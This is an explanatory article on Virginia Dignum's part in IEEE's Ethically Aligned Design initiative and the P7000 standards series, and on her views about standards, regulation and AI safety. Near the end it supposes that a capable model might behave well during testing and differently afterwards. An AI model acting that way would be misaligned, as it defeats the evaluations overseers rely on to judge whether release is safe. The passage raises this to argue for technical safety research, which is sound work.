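# Virginia Dignum, IEEE Ethically Aligned Design and AI standards

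## The IEEE initiative, its guidance and its standards

Virginia Dignum is a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden. "Responsible AI" is her term for developing and using artificial intelligence so that people and organisations remain answerable for it. She sat on the Executive Committee of the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (the Global Initiative) and, according to recent biographies, co-chairs its renewed form, Global Initiative 2.0. The Global Initiative's members wrote IEEE's guidance document *Ethically Aligned Design* (EAD) and proposed the P7000 series of standards on ethical questions in AI.

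### Standards, guidelines, laws and certificates

IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional organisation that had over 420,000 members in more than 160 countries when version 2 of EAD came out. Its Standards Association develops technical standards, and IEEE reported in April 2016 that over 1,100 were in force and more than 500 were in preparation. Few of the association's standards concern ethics. The approvals that IEEE (2026) lists for one recent summer include standards on lightning shielding for substations, vehicle-to-vehicle communication for drones, and AI literacy.

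A standard is a specification agreed by consensus in a recognised body. Its use is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. According to the notices at the front of ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the international edition of IEEE 7000, unpaid volunteers write IEEE's standards and need not be IEEE members. IEEE runs the procedure and makes rules to keep it fair, but it does not test or verify what the volunteers write. In the same notices, IEEE warns users that complying with a standard does not amount to complying with the law.

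A guideline goes through less procedure than a standard. Any group can issue one, and Ethically Aligned Design carries a disclaimer that its recommendations are the informed opinions of committee members and not the position of IEEE. Guidelines and voluntary standards are both forms of soft governance, rules that guide conduct without legal force. A law binds people whether or not they agreed to it, and lawmakers can give a standard legal force by citing it. A certificate is a formal statement, after an assessment, that a product, process or organisation meets stated criteria. Those criteria may come from a standard, but someone still has to assess whether they are met before anything is certified.

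### The Global Initiative and its guidance

IEEE announced the initiative on 5 April 2016 under the name Global Initiative for Ethical Considerations in the Design of Autonomous Systems. It was part of Industry Connections, a Standards Association programme for developing ideas that may later become standards. The Executive Committee was to give strategic guidance, while other committees would propose standards projects and wording for codes of conduct.

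In a later account, IEEE described the initiative's aim as getting beyond "the paranoia and the uncritical admiration" surrounding autonomous technology. The initiative's stated mission was at first to educate and train "every technologist" to prioritize ethical considerations. A year later, the wording was "every stakeholder", which the members defined to include governments as well as companies and universities. In the same account, IEEE listed successive versions of EAD and ideas for standards projects as the two main outputs.

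IEEE released version 1 of *Ethically Aligned Design* on 13 December 2016 as a draft for public comment. Over a hundred people contributed. Eight committees each wrote a section, naming "issues" and answering them with "candidate recommendations", more than eighty in all. Some issues are institutional, such as degree programmes that leave out ethics or staff who lack the power to raise concerns. Others are technical, such as the use of components whose workings nobody can inspect. The public sent more than two hundred pages of comments.

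Version 2, also a draft, followed in December 2017. By then the initiative had more than 250 contributors, with new members from China, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil, and the draft covered more than 120 issues. It added five sections, on policy, classical ethics, well-being, affective computing (systems that detect or simulate emotion) and mixed reality. IEEE's *Executive Summary* of this version set out a plan for the final text, in which members would vote on which candidate recommendations to keep, under consensus rules from the Standards Association.

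The First Edition came out in 2019, with eleven chapters and close to 300 pages. It lacks the chapters on autonomous weapons, extended reality (formerly the mixed reality section), and the safety of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, because the three committees responsible did not finish in time. Anyone who cites EAD on weapons or superintelligence is therefore probably citing one of the drafts.

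The General Principles grew with each version. Version 1 had four, on human rights, responsibility, transparency, and education and awareness. Version 2 had five, and the First Edition has eight:

1. Human rights: people create and operate systems so as to respect, promote and protect internationally recognised human rights.
2. Well-being: creators adopt increased human well-being as a primary criterion of success.
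3. Data agency: creators enable individuals to access their data, share it securely and keep control over their identity.
4. Effectiveness: creators and operators provide evidence that a system works and is fit for its purpose.
5. Transparency: the basis of any particular decision should always be discoverable.
6. Accountability: systems provide an unambiguous rationale for all decisions.
7. Awareness of misuse: creators guard against all potential misuses and risks of a system in operation.
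8. Competence: creators specify the knowledge and skill that safe and effective operation requires, and operators adhere to it.

In the original wording, seven of the eight principles contain "shall", which standards writers reserve for mandatory requirements. But on their own, the principles give an assessor little to check. A standard would have to specify, for example, how unambiguous a rationale must be and how a company could show that it had guarded against every potential misuse.

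### From proposal to standard

Members of the Global Initiative could suggest a standard but not issue one, and every proposal had to pass through the Standards Association's ordinary procedure. The procedure begins with a project authorisation request, a form that gives the title and names the sponsoring committee. If the Standards Board approves the request, the project receives a number with a "P" in front, which is dropped on publication, and a working group starts to draft. A separate balloting group votes and comments on the draft, the working group answers the comments, and the Board makes the final decision.

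IEEE 7000, the *Standard Model Process for Addressing Ethical Concerns during System Design*, was the first project to follow this route. IEEE (2021) dates the project's approval to 30 June 2016, less than three months after the launch and more than five months before version 1 of EAD. So the project cannot have come from the published guidance, although it came from the same group of people.

Sarah Spiekermann of the Vienna University of Economics and Business, who was vice-chair of the working group, recounted the drafting in Technology and Society's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (2022). The group started from her textbook on ethical IT innovation, which drew on value sensitive design, a method of asking the people a technology affects what matters to them. The group therefore preferred to explore values case by case rather than work from a ready-made list of principles, so IEEE 7000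 is not a stricter wording of the eight General Principles. IEEE 7001, on transparency, has a closer link to EAD, since IEEE (2021) credits a recommendation in EAD's chapter on principles with prompting that working group.

The group also decided early on that the standard should not focus mainly on better AI or accountable algorithms, because its members thought this would narrow its mission. Spiekermann wrote the first draft in the summer of 2017. Subgroups then worked on the order of the processes, control over data, risk-based design and the ethical foundations. Researchers tried out the 2018 draft in case studies. The group then spent two years revising the standard and replied to over a thousand comments from three ballots.

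Spiekermann counts 154 experts who took part at some point, 34 of them as working group members. Seventy-seven people voted, and 93 per cent approved. That is strong agreement, but she describes the participants as self-selected. The Board approved the seventh draft on 16 June 2021, and IEEE published it on 15 September.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) then adopted the standard through a fast-track procedure for partner organisations, and ISO published it in November 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. Adoption brought the standard into the system to which national standards bodies belong, but did not make it compulsory.

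### What IEEE 7000 requires

The standard covers the early stages of a system's life, when its makers are still deciding what to build and how. An organisation can fit the five processes into its existing development method. According to ISO/IEC/IEEE, the standard suits products such as a care robot for a nursing home.

The team first describes the context of use, which covers how and where the robot will operate and whom it will affect. Those affected include residents and nurses, but also relatives and visitors who never touch the robot. The team must also consider how much control it has over the parts it does not make. For example, if the robot sends speech to another firm's servers, the manufacturer depends on that firm to keep some of its privacy promises.

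Next the team elicits values from these stakeholders and ranks them. The standard bases its questions on three ethical theories: utilitarianism for benefits and harms, virtue ethics for what long use of the robot would do to people's character, and duty ethics for the principles they feel bound to uphold. The working group recommended that teams also consult the cultural and spiritual traditions of the place where the system will run. The answers may well conflict. Residents might put privacy first while their relatives put safety first, so the organisation has to set an order of priority and be open about it.

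The third process converts the ranked values into what the standard calls ethical value requirements, which engineers can handle alongside the functional requirements. "Privacy" is too vague to build, so a team might turn it into a requirement it can design and test, such as "The bedroom camera stays off unless the resident has agreed to its use or has fallen."

In risk-based design, the team chooses among technical options by considering how each requirement might fail and how much harm would follow. A software setting would keep the camera off most of the time. A physical shutter costs more but is harder to defeat, so the choice depends on how high privacy ranked.

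Throughout this sequence, the team practises transparency management by keeping its decisions traceable and communicating them, so that a user, an auditor or a public agency can follow a design feature back to the value behind it. Spiekermann presents the whole sequence as a remedy for a problem inside companies, where product planners and engineers work in separate processes and ethical requirements get lost between them.

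The working group acknowledged that IEEE 7000 does not set out what is ethical and gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for fairness or privacy. Using the standard cannot guarantee an ethical system, because the result depends on "the moral capabilities and choices of those who use the standard". Conformity shows that an organisation followed a procedure, but a manufacturer could complete every step and still rank the residents' privacy last.

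The standard has another limit that matters for current AI. It suits systems with a known context, and its text gives the example of a chat system for medical advice. It is less usable for generic products, such as a computer chip with many possible uses. A company that builds a medical adviser on a general-purpose language model could therefore apply the standard without much trouble, but the model's developer would find that harder without a definite group of stakeholders to ask.

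### The rest of the series

By December 2017 the Standards Board had authorised eleven projects, P7000 to P7010. Eight of them have led to published documents. The table shows the status of the projects in late 2026, based on IEEE's portfolio list and its newer pages on individual projects.

| Number | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 7000 | Ethical concerns in system design | Published September 2021 |
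| 7001 | Transparency of autonomous systems | Published March 2022 |
| 7002 | Data privacy process | Published; 2022 standard |
| 7003 | Algorithmic bias | Published January 2025 |
| P7004 | Child and student data | In progress |
| 7005 | Employers' use of staff data | Published; 2021 standard |
| P7006 | AI agents that manage personal data | Apparently lapsed |
| 7007 | Formal vocabularies for ethical robotics | Published November 2021 |
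| P7008 | Nudging by autonomous systems | In progress, at draft stage |
| 7009 | Fail-safe design | Published; 2024 standard |
| 7010 | Effects on human well-being | Published; 2020 recommended practice |

The status of P7006 is unclear. The project form, IEEE's *Standard for Personal Data Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agent* (2017), has an expiry date of 31 December 2021, and the portfolio list does not include the project as either a standard or work in progress. Part of its purpose was to let people set their own terms for the use of their data. IEEE 7012, a later member of the series, similarly describes how individuals can offer privacy terms that a website's or an AI agent's software can read and accept. IEEE (2026) published it in January 2026, eight years after the Board approved the project to develop it.

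Such delays are common in the series. According to Horizon's *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!*, the bias standard took seven years. When IEEE (2025) released it, the market was full of general-purpose language models that did not exist when the work began. IEEE's *Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* is still a draft, though the project dates from June 2017. The current authorisation for IEEE's *Standard for Child and Student Data Governance* dates from June 2020.

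The series has kept growing. IEEE has published a standard on systems that imitate empathy (7014) and a companion on general-purpose AI in partner-like roles (7014.1), and in mid-2026 the Board approved the standard on data and AI literacy (7015). In the spring, IEEE (2026) authorised a follow-on to 7007 that will classify the risks of AI systems. IEEE's *PARs Under Development* lists, among others, projects on the trustworthiness of news sources (P7011), generative and agentic AI in businesses (P7022), forensic technology (P7024) and robots in family homes (P7027). IEEE reviews each published standard at least once every ten years, so IEEE 7000 is due for review by 2031.

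## What the records show about Dignum's part

Dignum was on the Global Initiative's Executive Committee when each of the three versions of EAD came out. She also belonged to a committee that wrote one of the chapters, and for a time she co-chaired another committee that had no chapter. IEEE names contributors by committee or chapter, so its lists do not show which passages she wrote.

### Her seat on the Executive Committee

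The announcement that launched the initiative in April 2016 did not name the committee's members. Dignum was a member by 13 December 2016, when IEEE published version 1 of EAD with the members' biographies, and she may have been one from the start.

Dignum was then an associate professor at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. According to the biography, she studied how to express moral and social norms formally enough for software to use them. She had also spent more than 12 years in consultancy and system development. The biography is not fully reliable, since it dates her doctorate to 2014 and later biographies give 2004.

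The committee grew slightly after the first version, and Dignum's other role changed:

| Version of EAD | Executive Committee, with officers | Her other listed role |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, December 2016 | 15 people | Member of the Embedding Values committee |
| Version 2, December 2017 | 17 people | Joint chair of the Industry committee |
| First Edition, 2019 | 17 people | Contributor to the Embedding Values chapter |

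Dignum is one of only ten people on all three lists. The others include the three officers: Raja Chatila, a French roboticist, as chair; Kay Firth-Butterfield, a barrister, as vice-chair; and John Havens, a writer on technology and well-being, as executive director. The first committee also had members from Cisco, the chipmaker NXP and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI.

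The Executive Committee guided strategy, while the topic committees wrote the chapters. Many people did both jobs, including Francesca Rossi, who sat on the Executive Committee while co-chairing the Embedding Values committee. Little is public about the Executive Committee's decisions, but IEEE says the committee agreed in 2023 to renew the initiative.

Alan Winfield, a roboticist who co-chaired the committee on general principles, wrote just after version 1 came out that most meetings in the first year took place by phone and that the timetable was very demanding (Winfield, 2016). He doubted that the initiative could have published so quickly without the energy of its executive director, Havens, which suggests that Havens drove much of the daily work. A seat on the Executive Committee does not by itself show how much Dignum or any other member did.

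Her employers and hosts continued to mention the seat. Delft Design for Values Institute's *Designing for Well-Being and Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2017) reported that Dignum, then the institute's executive director, and several colleagues had contributed to the initiative. After she moved to Sweden, Umeå University listed the seat in her biography. So did Hansson, in *Virginia Dignum elected to the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences*, although he called the body the "IEEE Initiative on Ethically Aligned Design". Loughborough University's *Professor Virginia Dignum*, a profile for a fellowship in 2021–22, still included it. Such biographies usually draw on what the person supplies, so they are weaker evidence than IEEE's own lists, but in this case the two agree.

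### The 2016 conference in The Hague

In its launch announcement, IEEE said it planned to hold the initiative's first face-to-face meeting at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI), which was to open in The Hague that August. Dignum co-chaired the conference, according to her biography in version 1 of EAD. The entry *22nd ECAI 2016* in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists her among the seven editors of the proceedings.

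On 4 November 2015, five months before IEEE launched its initiative, Dignum (2015), in *ECAI 2016; First call for papers*, gave the conference's general theme as "AI for human values". She noted that the venue was in sight of the Peace Palace, the seat of the International Court of Justice. The following June, Dignum (2016), in *ECAI 2016*, advertised a public session on AI and human values in the palace. Her message did not mention the meeting IEEE had announced two months earlier.

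Winfield recalled that members met in The Hague at the end of August. Dignum helped to run the host conference, but none of these accounts credits her with organising the IEEE meeting. Her work on the conference may have led to her seat on the Executive Committee, or she may already have had the seat, since the dates fit either order.

### Her committees and the P7000 projects

In version 1, Dignum is one of 25 members of the committee on embedding values into autonomous systems. Rossi and the roboticist AJung Moon chaired it. The committee's chapter is about how designers can identify the norms of a particular community, build them into a system and check that the system follows them.

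This is close to Dignum's own research, but other members had similar interests. Catholijn Jonker, also of Delft, served on the same committee. Her paper with Dignum for the 2016 conference examined when a change of rules counts as a legal change. The overlap therefore cannot show that a passage came from Dignum rather than from Jonker or someone else.

By 2019 the chapter had more than thirty named contributors, and Dignum was still one of them. In the First Edition, IEEE warns that the text does not necessarily reflect every contributor's views, and it asks readers to cite the Global Initiative as the author. For example, the chapter recommends that designers make systems open to strong testing by outsiders such as regulators and accident investigators. The initiative recommends this and Dignum contributed to the chapter, but attributing the recommendation to her would require something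 she wrote or said herself.

Dignum's only documented post as a chair was on an Industry committee, which she chaired with Malavika Jayaram, according to IEEE's summary of version 2 (2017). The committee was in a group that handled supporting tasks, such as communications, outreach and the glossary, and it was not responsible for any of version 2's thirteen sections. IEEE's list does not describe the committee's work. The list of chairs in the First Edition (2019) includes neither an Industry committee nor Dignum, so she was no longer a committee chair by then.

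The P7000 projects had their own working groups, with separate memberships. By the end of 2017 these groups had more than 400 members, well above the initiative's own membership. Some people belonged to both the initiative and a working group. The biography of Philip Hall, who sat on the Executive Committee with Dignum, mentions that he was in the P7000 working group. Dignum's biography mentions no working group, and neither do her later ones from Delft and Umeå.

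The First Edition also gives the origins of the 14 projects then under way. IEEE credits EAD committees with inspiring eight of them:

- The committee on design methods inspired P7000.
- The general principles committee inspired P7001, on transparency.
- The personal data committee inspired P7002, P7004, P7005 and P7006.
- The affective computing committee inspired P7008, on nudging.
- The well-being committee inspired P7010.

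For the other six, IEEE names only the technical society that supported the project. It does not credit the Embedding Values committee with any of the 14. Members of that committee could still have influenced a standard informally or joined a working group as individuals. Sarah Spiekermann of the IEEE 7000 working group, for example, also contributed to the First Edition's chapter on embedding values.

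Dignum had a documented seat on the parent initiative but no recorded role in drafting a standard. She may still have taken part in drafting one, because a short biography can leave out a working group. If Andreas Theodorou or another member of her Umeå group helped write P7001, that would be their contribution, not hers.

### The omitted chapter on superintelligence

Versions 1 and 2 both had a committee on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence, but Dignum was not a member. IEEE described AGI as a system that performs tasks at least as well as a human in several areas. The committee had six members in version 1. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute chaired it, and the other members included Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley.

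In version 1 the committee warned that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable, and that safety may be hard to add afterwards. It thought future AI might change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The summary of version 2 is more guarded. It refers to "alleged" AGI and attributes the claim of growing danger to "some theories", but it also states that some designs for AGI probably cannot be aligned with human interests.

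The committee's chapter is one of the three missing from the First Edition. IEEE left them out "for timing reasons" but said it might publish them later, once they had passed review.

The review criteria are another possible explanation for the omission. Reviewers considered how mature each chapter was, whether it fitted IEEE's policy statements, and whether IEEE could stay neutral in areas where it might later be active. A chapter on superintelligence might have done poorly on any of these, but IEEE does not connect the criteria with the omission.

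There is also no evidence that Dignum had a part in the omissions. Her seat on the Executive Committee is a poor reason to suspect she did, because Mallah was also a member, as was Monique Morrow, who co-chaired the missing chapter on extended reality. If the committee discussed the omissions, chairs of two of the three missing chapters could have argued against them.

### Global Initiative 2.0

In 2023 the Executive Committee agreed to renew the initiative, which became Global Initiative 2.0. IEEE justified the renewal by citing the spread of generative AI and the growing number of organisations that build and use it. The organisers were especially concerned about disinformation and its effects on politics and public trust.

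On its page about the renewed initiative, IEEE lists four lines of work. A subgroup will explore a new family of standards for generative AI and large language models. Other members will prepare toolkits for particular industries and for governments, linked to IEEE's certification work. A community of "AI Safety Champions" will share knowledge and good practice. The fourth is a campaign to publicize the existing 7000 series, which IEEE evidently thought was not well enough known.

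The initiative also plans a report called "Beyond Risk Framing in AI Governance", meant to move governance from reducing risks one by one to designing for safety from the outset, including in the development of generative models. Part of the reasoning, according to IEEE on the initiative's working site, is that reliability engineers have a settled concept of safety, but people often misunderstand or misuse it when they apply it to a socio-technical system (a technology together with the people, institutions and rules around it). The organisers see this as a problem for policymakers as well as engineers.

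In October 2026, three years after the committee agreed to the renewal, IEEE's page still described the report as future work. That suggests the report had not appeared, but the page may be out of date. It describes the initiative as "over eight years" old, so it was probably written around 2024.

Dignum's role in the renewed initiative is less certain than her earlier one. Deep Learning Indaba's *Professor at Umea University*, a biography from an African machine learning organisation, lists her as co-chair of Global Initiative 2.0. TU Wien's *Virginia Dignum* also lists her as co-chair of the initiative, but omits the "2.0". The two biographies describe several of her posts in similar terms and may draw on the same text, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

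IEEE's pages on the renewed initiative do not name any chairs, and Dignum's Umeå page lists IEEE membership among her past roles. That entry may refer to her old seat on the Executive Committee, which would not conflict with the biographies, or it could mean that she has since stepped down as co-chair. Until IEEE names the chairs, it is safest to say only that recent biographies describe her as co-chair.

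### The UN advisory body and the standards exchange

Dignum also took part in discussions of AI standards outside IEEE. On 26 October 2023 the United Nations appointed her to its High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, which was to propose ways of governing AI internationally. Umeå University's *Virgina Dignum new member of the United Nation's AI Body* (2023) described her as the only representative of Sweden among the body's 38 experts. She welcomed the aim of global governance and said it should use the many regional initiatives. TU Wien lists her as a former member.

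The advisory body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. One of its recommendations was an AI standards exchange, where standards organisations, companies and civil society would keep a register of definitions and standards, assess them and look for gaps. The proposal addressed the problem that several organisations, including IEEE, ISO and IEC, write AI standards, and a company or regulator may not know which standards apply or whether they conflict.

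The International AI Standards Exchange was launched in 2025, with IEEE taking part. Dignum had a leading role at IEEE and a seat on the body that proposed the exchange. But the proposal, like EAD, was a collective product. The biographies from Umeå and Vienna do not credit her with writing it or with bringing IEEE into the exchange. IEEE also had its own reasons to join, since it publishes AI standards and wanted them to be better known.

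## What Dignum has argued about standards

Dignum has written far more about responsibility than about standards. Her clearest case for standards takes up two paragraphs of a 2022 paper. Her earlier work explains how designers can turn values into requirements, a task standards might help with. Her more recent writing is mostly about regulation and power.

### From a value to a requirement

In *Responsible Autonomy*, Dignum (2017) listed the IEEE initiative, whose Executive Committee she already sat on, among the efforts that had grown out of rising interest in AI ethics. The paper is mainly about how a machine could weigh moral choices, such as when a care robot must choose between what a patient wants and the best care. Dignum set aside regulation and codes of conduct as separate topics.

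Dignum's work bears on standards through her account of Design for Values, a method that turns abstract values into norms and then into concrete system requirements. Design for Values is another name for value-sensitive design, which IEEE 7000 also draws on. Designers first identify a society's values. They then decide who or what will make the moral decisions: a human user, the rules and infrastructure around the system, or the system itself. Finally, they link the values to formal requirements.

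Dignum links values, norms and requirements in a hierarchy, an idea she took from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel. Each requirement exists for the sake of a norm, and each norm for the sake of a value. Meeting a requirement counts as meeting the norm, but only in a given context. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, the text of a keynote, Dignum (2022) added that norms must be comprehensive enough that fulfilling them amounts to respecting the value. She also wanted designers to document whom they consulted and how.

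In an invented example, not one of Dignum's, a clinic wants software that records consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. The value at stake is privacy.

| Level | In the clinic | What a standard could fix | What depends on context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Privacy | A list of values that designers must consider | How privacy ranks against, say, complete medical records |
| Norm | The clinic keeps a recording only as long as the patient's care requires | What counts as keeping a recording, including in backups | How long care requires it, and whether to record at all |
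| Requirement | The system deletes all audio within 24 hours of the doctor approving the notes | A test method and the records to keep | The 24-hour limit |

A tester could run 200 mock consultations, approve the notes, and then search every server and backup a day later. The system fails the test if any audio file is left.

Passing the test does not guarantee patients' privacy, because the written notes outlast the audio. If the whole hospital can open the notes, deleting the recording achieves little, so the team would also need a requirement on who has access. A single international time limit on keeping recordings would be wrong for some patients. Those at a psychiatric clinic may object to any recording, while a patient in a dispute over treatment may want the clinic to keep the audio for months. A common definition of deletion would help them all, since otherwise a supplier could claim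 to have deleted files that are still in a backup.

In a 2017 paper, Dignum cites the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who found that people in different cultures hold much the same basic values but rank them differently. In her example, a self-driving car that prioritizes pleasure would be more likely to protect its passenger, while one that prioritizes benevolence might protect pedestrians. If Schwartz is right, an international committee can probably agree on a list of values but not on how to rank them.

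### The 2022 argument for standards

Dignum has cited her 2019 book *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* for her view that AI is a socio-technical system and not just software. In a 2020 article on socio-legal governance, she and Andreas Theodorou called for concrete policies after several years of high-level guidelines.

Dignum (2022), in *Relational Artificial Intelligence*, then made the case for standards directly. It runs roughly as follows:

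1. A standard sets out an agreed way of doing things, as a minimum specification.
2. Organisations gain a common vocabulary, measures of quality and design methods, which can cut their costs. Consumers gain confidence in the products.
3. Most standards are voluntary, so they belong to soft governance.
4. Companies often have an interest in following them anyway, because this demonstrates due diligence and so limits their legal liability after an incident.
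5. Standards for AI can support public goals, particularly safety, security, robustness, explainability and the reduction of bias.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, which explains why a voluntary rule would change what a company does. Due diligence means taking reasonable care to find and prevent problems. If a hiring system turns out to reject older applicants, a company that had followed a recognised bias standard could show a court that it had looked for the problem. Otherwise, it would have to defend its own methods from scratch.

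Dignum gives no court cases or figures for this. The incentive also has a weakness, because evidence that a company followed the standard protects it whether or not its system is fair. If the standard is weak, the cheapest way to limit liability may be to complete the paperwork without making the system fairer.

For the fifth step she relied on a 2019 report by Peter Cihon of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre for research on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe). She used the report even though she often criticises that research community's picture of AI.

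Following Cihon, she called the work of the ISO and IEC committee on AI limited and preliminary, and she described the P7000 series as groundwork for later norms. She singled out the standard on well-being as already available, although IEEE had also published IEEE 7000 five months earlier. The passage does not mention her seat on the initiative's Executive Committee.

The third step has since become less true. Schiff (2026) observes in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* that regulators increasingly delegate governance to standards bodies. The European Union's AI Act relies on technical standards to spell out what its rules for high-risk systems require, so a company may follow a standard to satisfy a regulator as well as to prepare for a lawsuit. That gives companies a stronger reason to comply, but it also means that a bad or late standard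 does more harm.

In *More Skeptical About Standards (and value-aligned design and AI non-exceptionalism)*, Bryson (2023) recommended an article by Hadrien Pouget about the Act's dependence on standards that did not yet exist. Her doubts about standards had grown, although she had written a much-cited article on standards for ethical design with Alan Winfield of the Global Initiative.

### Standards beside laws, assessments and codes

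Dignum treats standards as one of five instruments. She calls some softer and others harder, but does not rank them by importance.

Dignum thought the European Commission was right to base its draft AI Act on risk, but she wanted lawmakers to focus on what a system does to people rather than whether it counts as AI. If a system wrongly identifies someone, the technique it uses makes no difference to that person. She also thought lawmakers should find out what existing law covers before adding to it.

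Organisations use impact assessments to work step by step through a system's likely effects, such as those on privacy and bias. The assessments cannot foresee everything, and Dignum did not want them to become another bureaucratic burden. Codes of conduct are for professionals. A code may not resolve a dilemma, but an engineer can refer to it when explaining a decision. Her fifth instrument is public awareness and participation. As an example she cites Elements of AI, a course that began in Finland and aims to teach the basics of AI to one per cent of EU citizens.

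She expected that a combination of instruments would be necessary because the problem is complex, and she left the question of which ones suit it best to research and experience. The clinic example suggests a more specific reason, which is that each instrument addresses a different part of the problem. A law could give patients the right to refuse a recording, and a standard could define deletion. An impact assessment might reveal that patients stop mentioning drug use once they know that software is listening, which neither the law nor the standard would do. An engineer who finds old audio in the backups could cite a professional code when reporting it.

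### Context and uniform rules

Dignum argues that responsibility lies with people, not with AI systems. In both 2022 papers she wrote that responsible AI gives organisations more to answer for, including their decision to use AI at all. This is stricter than her position in 2017, when she was willing to call a machine "directly responsible" for a decision in the sense of having caused it. On her later view, certifying a product cannot be enough, because the buyer still has to answer for using it.

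Dignum wrote that responsible AI takes more than ticking ethical "boxes", although she thought developers benefit from concrete steps. She held that a requirement such as transparency should not have one fixed definition for all AI systems, since its meaning depends on how people use the system.

This last limit is hard to reconcile with her description of standards as universally acknowledged specifications and a source of common vocabulary. If transparency means something different for each use, two companies can do quite different things and both claim to provide it.

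The second half of *Relational Artificial Intelligence* adds to the difficulty. Drawing on feminist ethics and on Ubuntu, an African philosophy that roots a person's identity in relationships with others, Dignum argues that what is right can depend on the time, the place and the people involved. She also finds something "technosolutionist" in "ethics by design", meaning that it treats a social problem as if it had a technical solution. Design for Values, which she recommended in her keynote the same year, may deserve a similar criticism if designers assume that meeting the list of requirements is enough.

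Standards writers can respond by specifying a procedure and leaving the answers open, as the IEEE 7000 group did. This allows for differences in context but doesn't guarantee any particular result. They can also standardize measurement. A single test for deletion would let patients compare clinics that set different time limits for keeping audio, and a maximum limit would stop any clinic from keeping it indefinitely.

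Dignum's two positions are compatible if standards settle the terms, tests and minimum levels, and the people affected help decide everything above the minimum. She does not work out this division in her 2022 papers. The positions conflict if anyone expects a standard to certify that a system is ethical.

In 2022 Dignum listed reducing bias among the goals that standards could support. In *The AI Paradox* (2026), an essay announcing her book of the same name, she argues that lowering a system's measured bias does not guarantee just results, because the system may still ignore past inequality or people's circumstances. These claims can both be true, but if they are, meeting a bias standard is not enough to show that a system's results are just.

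### The 2026 book and the summit in India

The book came out on 17 February 2026. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence Anyway?*, a review for The Nation, Tarnoff (2026) quotes the book's comparison of today's AI to "a car without brakes or seatbelts". Dignum argues that regulation lets innovation grow, just as brakes allow cars to go faster. She made much the same point in her 2022 keynote.

Clegg (2026), in a review of Dignum's *The AI Paradox*, found the book far stronger on problems than on solutions and concluded, "A practical roadmap it isn't." One passage Clegg quotes is Dignum's advice that ethical frameworks must be adaptable to different cultural contexts. The criticism is fair for standards, because a working group has to decide who may adapt a requirement, and by how much, before it can write a clause.

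On 20 February Dignum co-hosted a session at the AI Impact Summit in India with Jeanna Matthews. Both chair the Technology Policy Council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals. Digital Watch's *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact* (2026) includes a transcript. Dignum complained that people too often discuss safety in technical terms, such as model alignment (making a model pursue the aims its developers intend), red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) and scores on benchmarks.

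Dignum said that further development of these tools is crucial. But in her view they do not address what makes a system beneficial or harmful in use, which depends on incentives, the capacity to govern and the lives of the people affected. She later added that a system could perform exactly as its designers intended and still cause harm.

A welfare office might buy an accurate fraud detector but have no staff to hear appeals. Red teaming the model would not reveal this problem, and neither would a standard that covered only the model.

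Other speakers drew the boundary differently. Yannis Ioannidis, the president of ACM, thought the technology itself raises no social issue and should develop freely, with controls on its input data and its uses. Sara Hooker, who builds language models, asked that providers report which languages their models cover and what they have not tested for safety, a request that would fit easily into a standard. Hooker also warned that a conversation in which safety has to be everything to everyone is imprecise.

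Dignum's broader idea of safety faces a difficulty because a standards committee can specify a disclosure about languages, and even an appeals process for the welfare office, but cannot create the political will to pay for the staff.

### Severe risks and the case for technical work

Dignum has doubts about purely technical safety, and she also dislikes stories in which AI saves or destroys the world. In 2022 she objected that these stories leave people feeling that nothing can be done. In January 2026 she was sceptical that superintelligent machines were the most urgent threat, and thought the real risk was people giving up their own responsibility by treating AI as an autonomous decision-maker.

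Umeå University's *Virginia Dignum releases new book* (2026) reported in March that Dignum considered both stories misleading. In July she told the Carnegie Council in an interview that AI is not like the weather, because people build it and could choose not to. By September her objection had become a flat denial, in an essay titled "No, AI will not kill us all" from her series *Thinking in Public*. In the rest of the title, she warns against handing companies control without accountability.

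These are different claims, and the first doesn't support the last, because a story can discourage people and still be true. Warnings probably don't discourage everyone, either. In July Dignum wrote about "Pacing the Frontier", a statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort, so they evidently thought something could be done.

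Some of Dignum's statements about what AI cannot do are out of date. In February 2022, nine months before the release of ChatGPT, she wrote that AI could automate "simple, lesser" tasks and was largely incapable of understanding meaning. AI is no longer limited to such tasks. In April 2026, Tarnoff wrote that tools such as Claude Code were permanently changing how people make software. The 2026 book, as Tarnoff quotes it, still lists complex reasoning among the things AI struggles with, which is no longer true of the strongest models. Whether these models understand anything is partly a philosophical question that standards writers do not need to settle.

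Control matters more to her case. In 2017 and 2022, she described AI systems as fully under the control and responsibility of their owners or users. Tarnoff objects that people can make things they neither understand nor control, such as large language models, whose own developers cannot say precisely why a model produces a particular answer.

Dignum had partly conceded this in 2017, when she wrote that people will not always be able to direct or predict the consequences of what adaptive systems do. People can still be responsible, as the owner of a dangerous dog is. But if standards writers assume that people have control, they may leave out tests of whether they do.

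Researchers who worry about severe risks start from this problem, as the Global Initiative's own committee on superintelligence did in 2016. Their best reply to Dignum is that even a regulator with ample staff and public support cannot tell whether a model is safe to release if nobody has invented a reliable test. A capable model might behave well during testing and differently afterwards, and consulting stakeholders would not reveal that. The technical research could take years, so it has to begin before the danger is obvious.

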